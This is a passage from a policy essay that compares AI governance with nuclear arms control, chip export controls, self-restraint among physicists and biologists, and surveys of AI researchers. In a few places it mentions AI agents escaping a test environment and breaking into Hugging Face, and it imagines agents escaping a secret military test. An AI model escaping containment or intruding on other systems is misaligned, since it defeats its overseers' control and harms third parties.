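| How an inspector could find them | Weighing, sampling, radiation detectors | Sales records, power use, visits to data centres | Searching computers, with the owner's help |
| Who can supply them | A few states with enrichment or reprocessing plants | A few companies, with most manufacturing in Taiwan | Anyone who has a copy |
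| What diversion leaves behind | A shortage in the accounts | A shortage in the accounts | The original file, unchanged |

Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material, but the difference is smaller than it seems. Uranium is only weakly radioactive, and an enrichment plant can fit inside a mountain, as Iran's at Fordow does. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on records, seals and dust samples. Chips leave no such dust, but they have serial numbers and sales records, and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity.

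Electricity use becomes a less reliable sign of large training runs as training becomes more efficient. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts, enough for a town. With a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, training a model of the same ability two years later would take about 900 chips drawing 1.3 megawatts, a load that could pass for that of an ordinary warehouse. A state could still detect the largest runs of the day, but it would miss a growing number of smaller runs that produce abilities it would once have worried about.

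The supply of advanced AI chips is at least as concentrated as supply in nuclear energy. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Since October 2022 the United States has used the concentration of chip supply to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, but Nvidia repeatedly got around the rules, for instance by designing chips just below the limits. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a smuggling network that dealt in at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The same month President Trump said he would allow sales of one of the smuggled chip models to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

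Those controls aim to keep a rival behind, and they give it little reason to cooperate. The NPT offered peaceful technology in return for inspections. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by O'Keefe discussed in Hatz's review, is closer to that bargain. States that joined would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) warn that arrangements run by a club of advanced states can widen global inequality, a complaint that many countries also make about the NPT.

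Control over chips also becomes less useful once training ends, because a trained model's weights fit on a few portable drives. An inspector can in principle detect that 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show no loss. Running the copy still takes chips, though far fewer than training did, so chip controls are better at limiting how many copies someone runs than at limiting who has one.

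### What inspectors could verify

Arms-control inspectors have often had to measure one thing without learning others. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned a Soviet missile that closely resembled a permitted one, and the Soviet Union did not want Americans studying the permitted design. The two sides agreed that inspectors could X-ray part of a missile canister as it left the factory, and measure neutrons at missile bases to tell three-warhead missiles from single-warhead ones.

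Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that AI would present many of the same difficulties as nuclear arms control. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, deal with well-funded cheats, and account for a whole country's stock of items with civil and military uses. Baker's fairly hopeful conclusion depends on substantial preparation. States would need secure and affordable ways to check how someone has used a chip without revealing the model or the data. They would also need to set up a partial inspection system early, with authority to expand it quickly if governments became alarmed. Baker expects states to accept less cost and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, because AI security has had a lower priority, though that could change as the dangers become more pressing.

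Baker's argument is strongest for rules about quantities, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Rules about how a model behaves would be harder to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts from any country can check against objective standards. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside a model, but their methods do not yet give results that experts everywhere would accept. An American inspector could perhaps confirm that a Chinese data centre had not exceeded a limit on computation, but not that a model trained there was safe.

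An agreement between the United States and China would resemble the American–Soviet missile treaties more than the NPT, because each side would inspect a rival of similar strength. Those treaties worked for years and then lapsed as relations worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

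### When rivals share safety technology

Rivals can also make each other safer without a treaty. In the 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States was safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not fire a missile. In the 1990s American technicians helped Russia fence, guard and count its nuclear material, including inside some of its most secret sites. Similar exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of Chinese spying.

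Ding (2024), also in Hatz's review, compares successful and failed American attempts to cooperate with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding finds that the outcome depended on the complexity of the technology and on trust. An engineer can quickly explain the idea of a coded lock without revealing how a warhead works. More complex systems require long technical cooperation, in which each side risks exposing sensitive information, so rivals share them only if they trust each other a great deal.

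Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an AI equivalent of the permissive action link, a safety technology that a country would want its competitors to use too. Simple measures, such as ways of isolating test computers, could probably spread through published papers. Monitoring a model's internal reasoning is closer to the complex end of Ding's range, since engineers helping a rival install a monitor might learn how the rival trains its models or reveal their own methods. Better safety technology can also tempt a country to take more risks. Stafford and colleagues (2022), whom Hatz also reviews, find in a model of a technology race that investment in safety can increase overall danger, because competitors respond by deploying less mature systems sooner.

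### The diplomacy of 2026

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a high-level Security Council meeting on AI held on 23 September 2026. There, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. President Trump had already dismissed international oversight of AI as a "globalist scheme", days before he was due to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping (Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

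Some governments went ahead without the United States. On 9 November France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The declaration stayed open for signature, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

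Developers that signed the declaration promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, a commitment that goes further than most laws in force. They agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and all the signatories promised to share information about serious incidents. The Dutch version of the text adds verification to the priorities in the Canadian one, but does not specify who would verify what. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it set no shared limits on risk.

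The Convention on Nuclear Safety also has no means of enforcement, but it obliges governments to report on a fixed schedule and answer questions from other member governments. The Paris Call would benefit much from adopting that procedure alone, which needs no inspectors. It would still miss most of the leading developers, because the governments that signed do not regulate them.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, called on states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He also wanted them to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The summit called for shared regional pools of chips, so that poorer countries would have some computing power of their own. Such pools could become part of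 a bargain like the NPT's, in which states that accept inspection get access to the technology.

Governments wrote the convention on notification of nuclear accidents in five months, but only after Chernobyl had frightened them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took about three years, and the NPT came about ten years after the first UN proposals against the spread of nuclear weapons. Judging by this history, a year is probably enough for an agreement to report AI incidents, but an inspectorate with access to American and Chinese data centres would almost certainly take longer.

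### Whether restraint delays the hazard or moves it

If the United States made its developers stop and no other country followed, the resulting delay would depend on how quickly somebody else could build what they had held back. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the cutting edge were free to download. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated that the best of these open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones.

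A foreign developer about three months behind would catch up in that time if it kept its pace during an American pause. The pause would delay the most advanced abilities by about three months, after which a developer outside American regulation would have them. If that developer also published its model's weights, nobody could recall the hazardous model.

Three months may be too short an estimate, because developers who are behind learn from those ahead by training on the leading models' answers and copying methods that work. If half of the foreign developer's progress came from such learning and a pause stopped it, catching up would take six months instead of three. But Chinese companies also have closed models, so the gap between the two countries could be smaller than the gap between closed and open models.

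A rule's effect on the lead depends on how long it delays developers. A rule that delayed every release by two weeks for outside tests would use up about a sixth of a three-month lead, and the delays would not add up if developers could train the next model during the tests. A rule that added two weeks of idle time to the development of each model would use up the whole lead after six or seven models. Better isolation of test computers might take a few days. American regulators could therefore require a good deal of testing and security without losing the lead, but could not impose a long pause unless China did the same.

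### Rivalry as an argument on both sides

Opponents of strict regulation argue that AI matters too much to national security for a country to slow itself down. Armies already use AI to choose targets, and in November Guterres told the Security Council that today's wars had become testing grounds for it. If a better model could find weaknesses in an enemy's networks before the enemy repaired them, even a few months' lead could matter in a war. A government that cannot verify a rival's promises also has to allow for the possibility that the rival will cheat. On this view, a country's safety rules would mainly help rivals that had fewer.

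The military value of AI is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to secure or test their models. A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the weights, so making developers guard them protects the military advantage. The United States also began licensing private reactors in 1954, during the nuclear arms race. It could do so fairly easily because those reactors were separate from the bomb programme, whereas in AI the regulated company may also supply the armed forces.

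Supporters of regulation think rivalry between states makes regulation more necessary. Competition encourages states to hurry, as it does companies, and Stafford and colleagues find it particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. An accident could also harm people outside the country that caused it. Armed forces have reason to be cautious too, because a weapon that malfunctions can kill their own people. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The United States went on to spend heavily on making its warheads safer while continuing the arms race.

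Armies and intelligence agencies will therefore probably demand models that follow orders and do not sabotage their users' operations. They have less reason to protect outsiders and can more easily hide a failure. If agents escaped from a secret military test the way OpenAI's agents escaped in July, the company they attacked might detect the intrusion but never learn whose agents they were.

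## What practitioners agree on and how regulation depends on it

Much of what safety inspectors enforce began as advice that engineers gave one another. A government can order a company to be careful, but it usually needs the people who do the work to explain what that involves. Practitioner consensus, meaning broad agreement among those people about hazards or good practice, can also lead researchers to accept limits on their own experiments. It can help persuade a government that a hazard is real, too. AI researchers may agree enough to write rules for testing models but not enough to stop a line of research.

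### How engineers' habits become rules

Congress first regulated steamboat boilers in 1838, when engineers still disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some blamed gases forming inside the boiler rather than excess pressure. The law required inspections but gave inspectors little guidance on what to look for, and boilers kept exploding. A second law in 1852 set a maximum pressure, required boilers to be tested with water at higher than their working pressure, and required boat engineers to have licences. Deaths from explosions then fell considerably.

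Factory boilers were regulated later, after an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905. Massachusetts wrote detailed boiler rules, but other states wrote different ones, so a manufacturer could build a boiler that was legal in one state and illegal in another. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers appointed a committee to write a single code, which the society published in 1915. Most states now enforce the code as law, and the NRC requires nuclear plants to follow the part on reactor components.

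British nuclear regulators use engineers' agreement more loosely, through "relevant good practice". ONR's *Exploring Relevant Good Practice in the nuclear industry* (2025) defines this as methods, standards or approaches that the industry widely accepts as effective. Under ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors, an operator that follows relevant good practice has normally reduced its risks as far as the law requires, and need not prove it with a detailed calculation. The practice must be good enough, but need not be the best that anyone has achieved. The guide ranks sources of good practice by the weight a court would probably give them. Officially approved codes come first, then the regulator's published guidance, then other written standards, including those of industry bodies, and finally unwritten practices well established in an industry.

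This good practice is not law, and an operator may use another method if it can show that the risk is just as low. But an inspector who sees the usual method everywhere may start to treat it as compulsory, and the British government recognised that people sometimes misapplied the idea of relevant good practice. ONR published a new policy on relevant good practice in September 2026. According to the summary reprinted with Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, the policy allows inspectors to draw on industries other than nuclear power and stresses that the law does not prescribe relevant good practice.

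ONR admits that the idea is less helpful when a design is new. The designer of an unfamiliar reactor has no established practice to follow and no operating record to cite, and cannot build a record without permission to operate. AI developers are nearly always in this position.

The European Union has tried to write down good practice for AI anyway. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models, with about a thousand people and organisations taking part, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while those that do not sign must show this some other way. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The drafters did not have to agree on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but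 they had much less experience to draw on than the boiler engineers, so the code will probably need frequent revision.

### The physicists' secret

Practitioners find it harder to restrain themselves than to write a code, because restraint means giving up work they want to do. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and two years later he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and scientific secrecy repugnant. When Szilard patented his ideas, they suspected him of wanting money.

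AI researchers are divided over extreme risk in much the same way as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were over the nuclear chain reaction. The discovery of fission in December 1938 made the chain reaction much easier to imagine. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions.

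In March 1939 Fermi's and Szilard's groups found that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Szilard and his friends then proposed that journals delay printing physicists' papers. Physicists would still submit them, so that the date of arrival would prove who had been first, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the plan but agreed to accept the majority's wish, and Niels Bohr went along with it though he doubted that it would work. Leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington promised their support.

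Joliot-Curie and his team in Paris refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues expected nuclear power long before any bomb. They needed to publish first to raise money for it. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with marginal positions in Columbia University's physics department. A mistaken American press release also suggested that the main result had already been published. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have seemed more plausible to them. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Within weeks, scientists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments, and both countries started official research.

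A pact of this kind fails if one member leaves it. If 20 laboratories each had a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet, and decided independently, the chance that all would do so would be about 36 per cent (0.95^20).

The physicists had more success in 1940 by relying on journals instead of laboratories. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American editors to send doubtful papers to a committee that advised on whether to publish them. He hoped to print the withheld papers later with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit. Smyth's official American account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, describes the scheme as purely voluntary and still nominally in effect in June 1945. By then it was little used, because most of the physicists had joined secret war work.

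Secrecy may have mattered most for the 1940 finding by Fermi's group that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Katja Grace concludes, in a study of Szilard summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that the secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons. The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that familiar American names had vanished from the journals and correctly inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

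By 1940, the war had made physicists more willing to take precautions, though they were not much more certain about the bomb than they had been in 1939. A few editors could now also stop a paper from being published, whatever its author thought.

### Biologists who paused their own work

In a July 1974 letter, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria might acquire new resistance to antibiotics, make toxins or carry genes from animal viruses. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its likely danger. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. James Watson, who had signed the 1974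 letter, opposed the restrictions, and Joshua Lederberg feared that they would become law.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. A university that broke them could lose federal grants, but the guidelines did not bind private companies. NIH began relaxing them in 1979, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were much safer than Berg's group had feared. The agreement did not extend to the armed forces, and the Soviet Union, whose scientists attended Asilomar, was soon using the same techniques in a secret biological weapons programme.

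Virologists have agreed less about whether to limit risky research. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted a year. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. One group of scientists had campaigned for limits, and another defended the research. The government lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review, which only a handful of projects ever went through. President Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025 and gave officials 120 days to write a stricter policy, but they missed the deadline.

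In December 2024, 38 scientists called on their colleagues not to create mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to digest them. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells.

| Restraint | What scientists or funders agreed | Who objected | Who could check | How long it held |
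|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Delay printing of results | Joliot-Curie's team | Nobody | A few weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Send doubtful papers to a committee | Few, once France was falling | Journal editors | Nominally until at least 1945 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Postpone some experiments | Some biologists | Colleagues | Seven months |
| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Precautions that match the danger | Watson and others | Universities and NIH | Still in force, much relaxed |
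| Bird flu, 2012 | Stop work on transmission | Some virologists | Colleagues | A year |
| Dangerous virus work, 2014 | Stop federal funding | Many virologists | Federal funders | Three years |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Do not create mirror bacteria | Some chemists and biologists | Funders, if they choose | Not yet tested |

Under the longest-lasting restraints, somebody outside the laboratory could refuse to publish or fund the work. These restraints also required less than a complete stop, since the Asilomar rules set out how biologists could continue and Breit's scheme offered authors credit later. The agreement on mirror life is stricter, but it is still easy to keep because nobody yet knows how to make a mirror bacterium and few careers depend on doing so.

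AI has neither of these checkpoints. The leading developers pay for their own experiments and can manage without journals. Goldstein recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that in March 2023 thousands of people, including AI scientists and Elon Musk, signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced models. No leading developer paused, and Musk founded xAI the same year. Most of the signatories had no frontier model to stop training, unlike those behind Berg's letter, who would otherwise have done the experiments themselves. The slowdown that Amodei and Altman now favour is closer to Berg's in this respect, but there is no equivalent of the grant-giver to enforce it.

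### How worried AI researchers are

Surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict one another, mainly because they ask different questions of different people.

The best-known survey is the 2023 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, run by AI Impacts. The largest, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked people to name their worries in their own words. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds. The newest is the ninth wave of a standing panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

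| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey, 2023 | 2,778 authors at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited | How likely is advanced AI to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints, 4.3% of those invited | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
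| Noetel, late 2025 | 272 international experts | How likely and severe are 24 kinds of harm? | Each more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Panel of experts from several fields | How likely is AI to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100? | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

O'Donovan's team give their response rate as 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they present the 3 per cent figure as "a clear corrective" to media hype about extinction. The low response rate probably did not hide a large group of researchers who worry most about extinction. If such researchers were half as likely as others to respond, their true share would still be about 6 per cent.

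But the question asked researchers for their greatest worry, and someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan's team also counted fears about alignment and control separately, and these made up another 4 per cent. Malicious use came first, at nearly 11 per cent, so no single worry dominated. 87 per cent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater.

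O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they could foresee the future, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that it may have been biased towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers explain that they ask similar questions in several wordings, because small changes affect the answers, and report the differences. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that exact percentages deserve little weight. The spread of opinion is better established. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others, summarised by O'Donovan's team, found that 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits.

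The more recent panels are less representative of people who build AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry, while the rest were economists and think-tank staff. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the Delphi study's headline number, a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions within five years. This number is also hard to interpret because it combines a dangerous ability with millions of deaths, and a government would respond to the two very differently.

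Experts come closer to agreement about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and even odds that it would happen by 2035 if it happened at all. Together these figures suggest a chance of roughly 31 per cent by 2035. Forecasters who were good at predicting other events gave a slightly higher figure for 2050, and the public gave a much lower one.

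Experts have also tended to underestimate AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, but that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 the panel expected AI to have a larger impact than it had predicted nine months earlier. Expert opinion is still changing, which is a problem for a regulator that waits for it to settle. O'Donovan's answers may also be out of date, since they were given two years before the break-in at Hugging Face.

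### Agreement about safety practices

People who disagree about extinction often agree about what a developer should do. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 50 possible safety practices to 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of those who replied, 98 per cent at least somewhat agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, hire outsiders to audit their models, restrict unsafe uses and have people try to break the safeguards. The sample was small and came largely from people already interested in AI safety. A later survey by Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts, including specialists in infrastructure, discrimination and weapons, to assess 27 measures. They rated incident reporting, pre-release outside audits and pre-release risk assessments highest across the different types of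 risk.

Evidence from broader samples is less specific but supports the same conclusion. O'Donovan's team report that 77 per cent of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing human-level AI directly. They also cite a Pew survey in which AI experts and the public wanted more regulation.

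A simple calculation shows why practices attract more agreement than predictions. A precaution is worth its cost if p × f × D is greater than C, where p is the yearly probability of an accident, f is the fraction of that probability the precaution removes, D is the damage and C is the precaution's yearly cost. Suppose that an accident would cost $10 billion and that either of two precautions would halve its probability:

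- Better isolation of test computers, at $10 million a year, is worthwhile if p is above 0.2 per cent.
- A month's delay each year, at $500 million, is worthwhile only if p is above 10 per cent.

A researcher who puts the probability of the accident at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 9 per cent would both isolate the computers and reject the delay. But a third researcher who thought the accident could cost $10 trillion would accept the delay at any probability above 0.01 per cent. Disagreement about extreme risk therefore has a large effect on whether researchers would support a pause, but hardly any on whether they would support cheap precautions.

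Experts can disagree about the details of even easy precautions. Two experts can both support outside testing but disagree about whether the tester should see the model's weights or be able to stop a release. People also do not always act on what they endorse in a survey. Few engineers would defend giving many agents the same password, but OpenAI's agents shared one before the Hugging Face break-in. High-hazard industries put uncontroversial precautions into binding rules partly because people in a hurry skip them.

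### Warnings to governments

Scientists can convince a government that a technology is powerful without making the government more careful with it. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible, and Roosevelt set up a committee. Smyth records that its first funds from the Army and Navy, early in 1940, came to $6,000. Grace, in MIRI's summary, finds that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. In Germany and Britain, the scientists who alerted their governments that spring helped start official research on the hazard they described. AI researchers who tell governments that AI could be as decisive as the bomb also risk speeding up its development, since some officials will want it sooner.

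In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered such fears greatly exaggerated. Other critics, including the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, had objected to the pause letter that March because it focused on imagined future systems and neglected people AI was already harming. The May statement proposed no rules, so executives could sign it without changing what their companies did.

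In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did politicians, clergy and celebrities, but the heads of the leading laboratories did not. Critics asked who would define superintelligence and how anyone would enforce the ban. Under the statement, scientists would have to agree that the work was safe before it went ahead, whereas the usual argument is that they must agree on the danger before a government can stop it. A nuclear operator similarly has to prove that a plant is safe.

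Warnings from inside the companies have continued in 2026. Goldstein notes that Amodei wrote in January of "a serious risk of a major attack" that could kill millions. In February Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. Robinson's essay in October was more useful to a regulator than these general warnings, because he described how the work was done and named industries that do it better. Officials can act on such details, for example by sending an inspector to look at a test environment.

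### Whether regulation has to wait for agreement

Governments have often regulated a hazard before experts agreed about it. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol to cut production of chemicals called CFCs. Scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the decisive measurements became public only in the following weeks and months. The 2014 halt to virus funding came while virologists were openly divided. NIH wrote its recombinant DNA guidelines without any known case of harm, and scientists eventually agreed that the danger had been smaller than feared. NIH could correct the guidelines fairly easily because it did not have to go to Congress to amend them.

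Agreement has also failed to produce rules. Doctors had agreed by the 1960s that asbestos causes cancer, but a court struck down most of an American ban in 1991, and the Environmental Protection Agency did not ban the last type in use until 2024. Goldstein observed in early 2026 that years of warnings from AI companies had not led to federal rules on AI safety, and concluded that only the companies could contain the risk, through a coalition with shared standards and security practices. But a coalition cannot bind a developer that refuses to join. Szilard met this problem in 1939, when French physicists refused to join him in withholding fission research from publication.

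Events seem to influence governments more than surveys do. The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2021), whose work Hatz reviews, found that the atomic bomb's impact and the sense of crisis around it led governments to seriously discuss proposals between 1944 and 1951 that would normally have looked naive or extreme. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models, but by August the White House was holding back releases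 too. Neither step followed a new agreement among AI researchers.

Regulation therefore does not always have to wait for consensus. A government can decide that a danger deserves attention while experts still argue over its size, but it cannot write a good prescriptive rule until somebody knows what works, as the steamboat law of 1838 showed. For AI, legislators could already require incident reports, secure test environments and outside testing. Most of the experts asked about these measures support them. Legislators have much less basis for specifying how developers should train a model to behave well, because researchers have no agreed method for that.

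### Expertise and self-interest

Practitioners usually have money or careers at stake in the rules they help to write. Joliot-Curie's team needed to publish first to attract funding, and biologists lobbied successfully in 1977 and 1978 against bills that would have turned the recombinant DNA guidelines into law. O'Donovan's team advise scepticism about risk assessments by anyone with a political or financial interest in the technology. In AI, this applies to people who warn of danger as well as to those who play it down. A safety researcher's grants may depend on the perceived danger, and a company that calls its product dangerous also tells investors that the product is powerful.

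Regulators can become too close to the people they learn from. In November 2026 ONR's chief executive signed a letter to the British finance minister on behalf of a new forum of nuclear company heads. The letter called existing regulation too slow. Pashby (2026), in *Former nuclear chief inspector ‘uncomfortable’ with letter sent to chancellor*, quotes a former chief inspector who did not believe that a regulator could have "a shared purpose with the industry that it is regulating". ONR may well be right that some of its procedures are slow, but signing the industry's letter will make it harder to persuade the public of this.

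Outsiders writing the rules alone would probably do worse, because they may ban something harmless or require a test that a developer can pass without being any safer. Regulators therefore let practitioners propose rules but try to keep the final decision. ONR invited operators, industry bodies and the public to comment on its revised safety principles for eight weeks last summer, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), but ONR writes the final version. American committees that draft safety standards commonly limit any one interest, such as manufacturers, to a third of the seats. In 1978 the government added members of the public to the NIH committee on recombinant DNA, which scientists had dominated.

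An AI committee could divide its seats among developers, customers, insurers and independent researchers. The researchers' seats would be the hardest to fill well. More than three-quarters of the people who answered O'Donovan's survey worked at universities or research organisations, but few academics have trained a frontier model or seen one before its release. Outside evaluators and government testing institutes have some of this experience, and they would gain more if the law guaranteed them access.

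A regulator can also give more weight to practitioners who speak against their own interests. The biologists who warned about mirror life were closing off research that some of them had hoped to do, and Robinson gave up his job. Developers' technical knowledge is valuable even when their motives are mixed, because a regulator can check a claim that a sandbox leaks or that a test is easy to cheat. It cannot do the same with a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The people who would bear that risk have as good a claim as the engineers to decide whether it is acceptable.

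## The cost of safety regulation for a valued technology

Safety regulation that holds back a technology may also harm the people it protects. Supporters of nuclear power argue that regulators made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal and gas instead, and that more people died as a result. For the same amount of electricity, nuclear power kills hundreds of times fewer people than coal, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima, because air pollution from coal plants kills people during normal operation. Nuclear power supplies only about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, roughly half its share in the mid-1990s.

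### Why reactors became expensive

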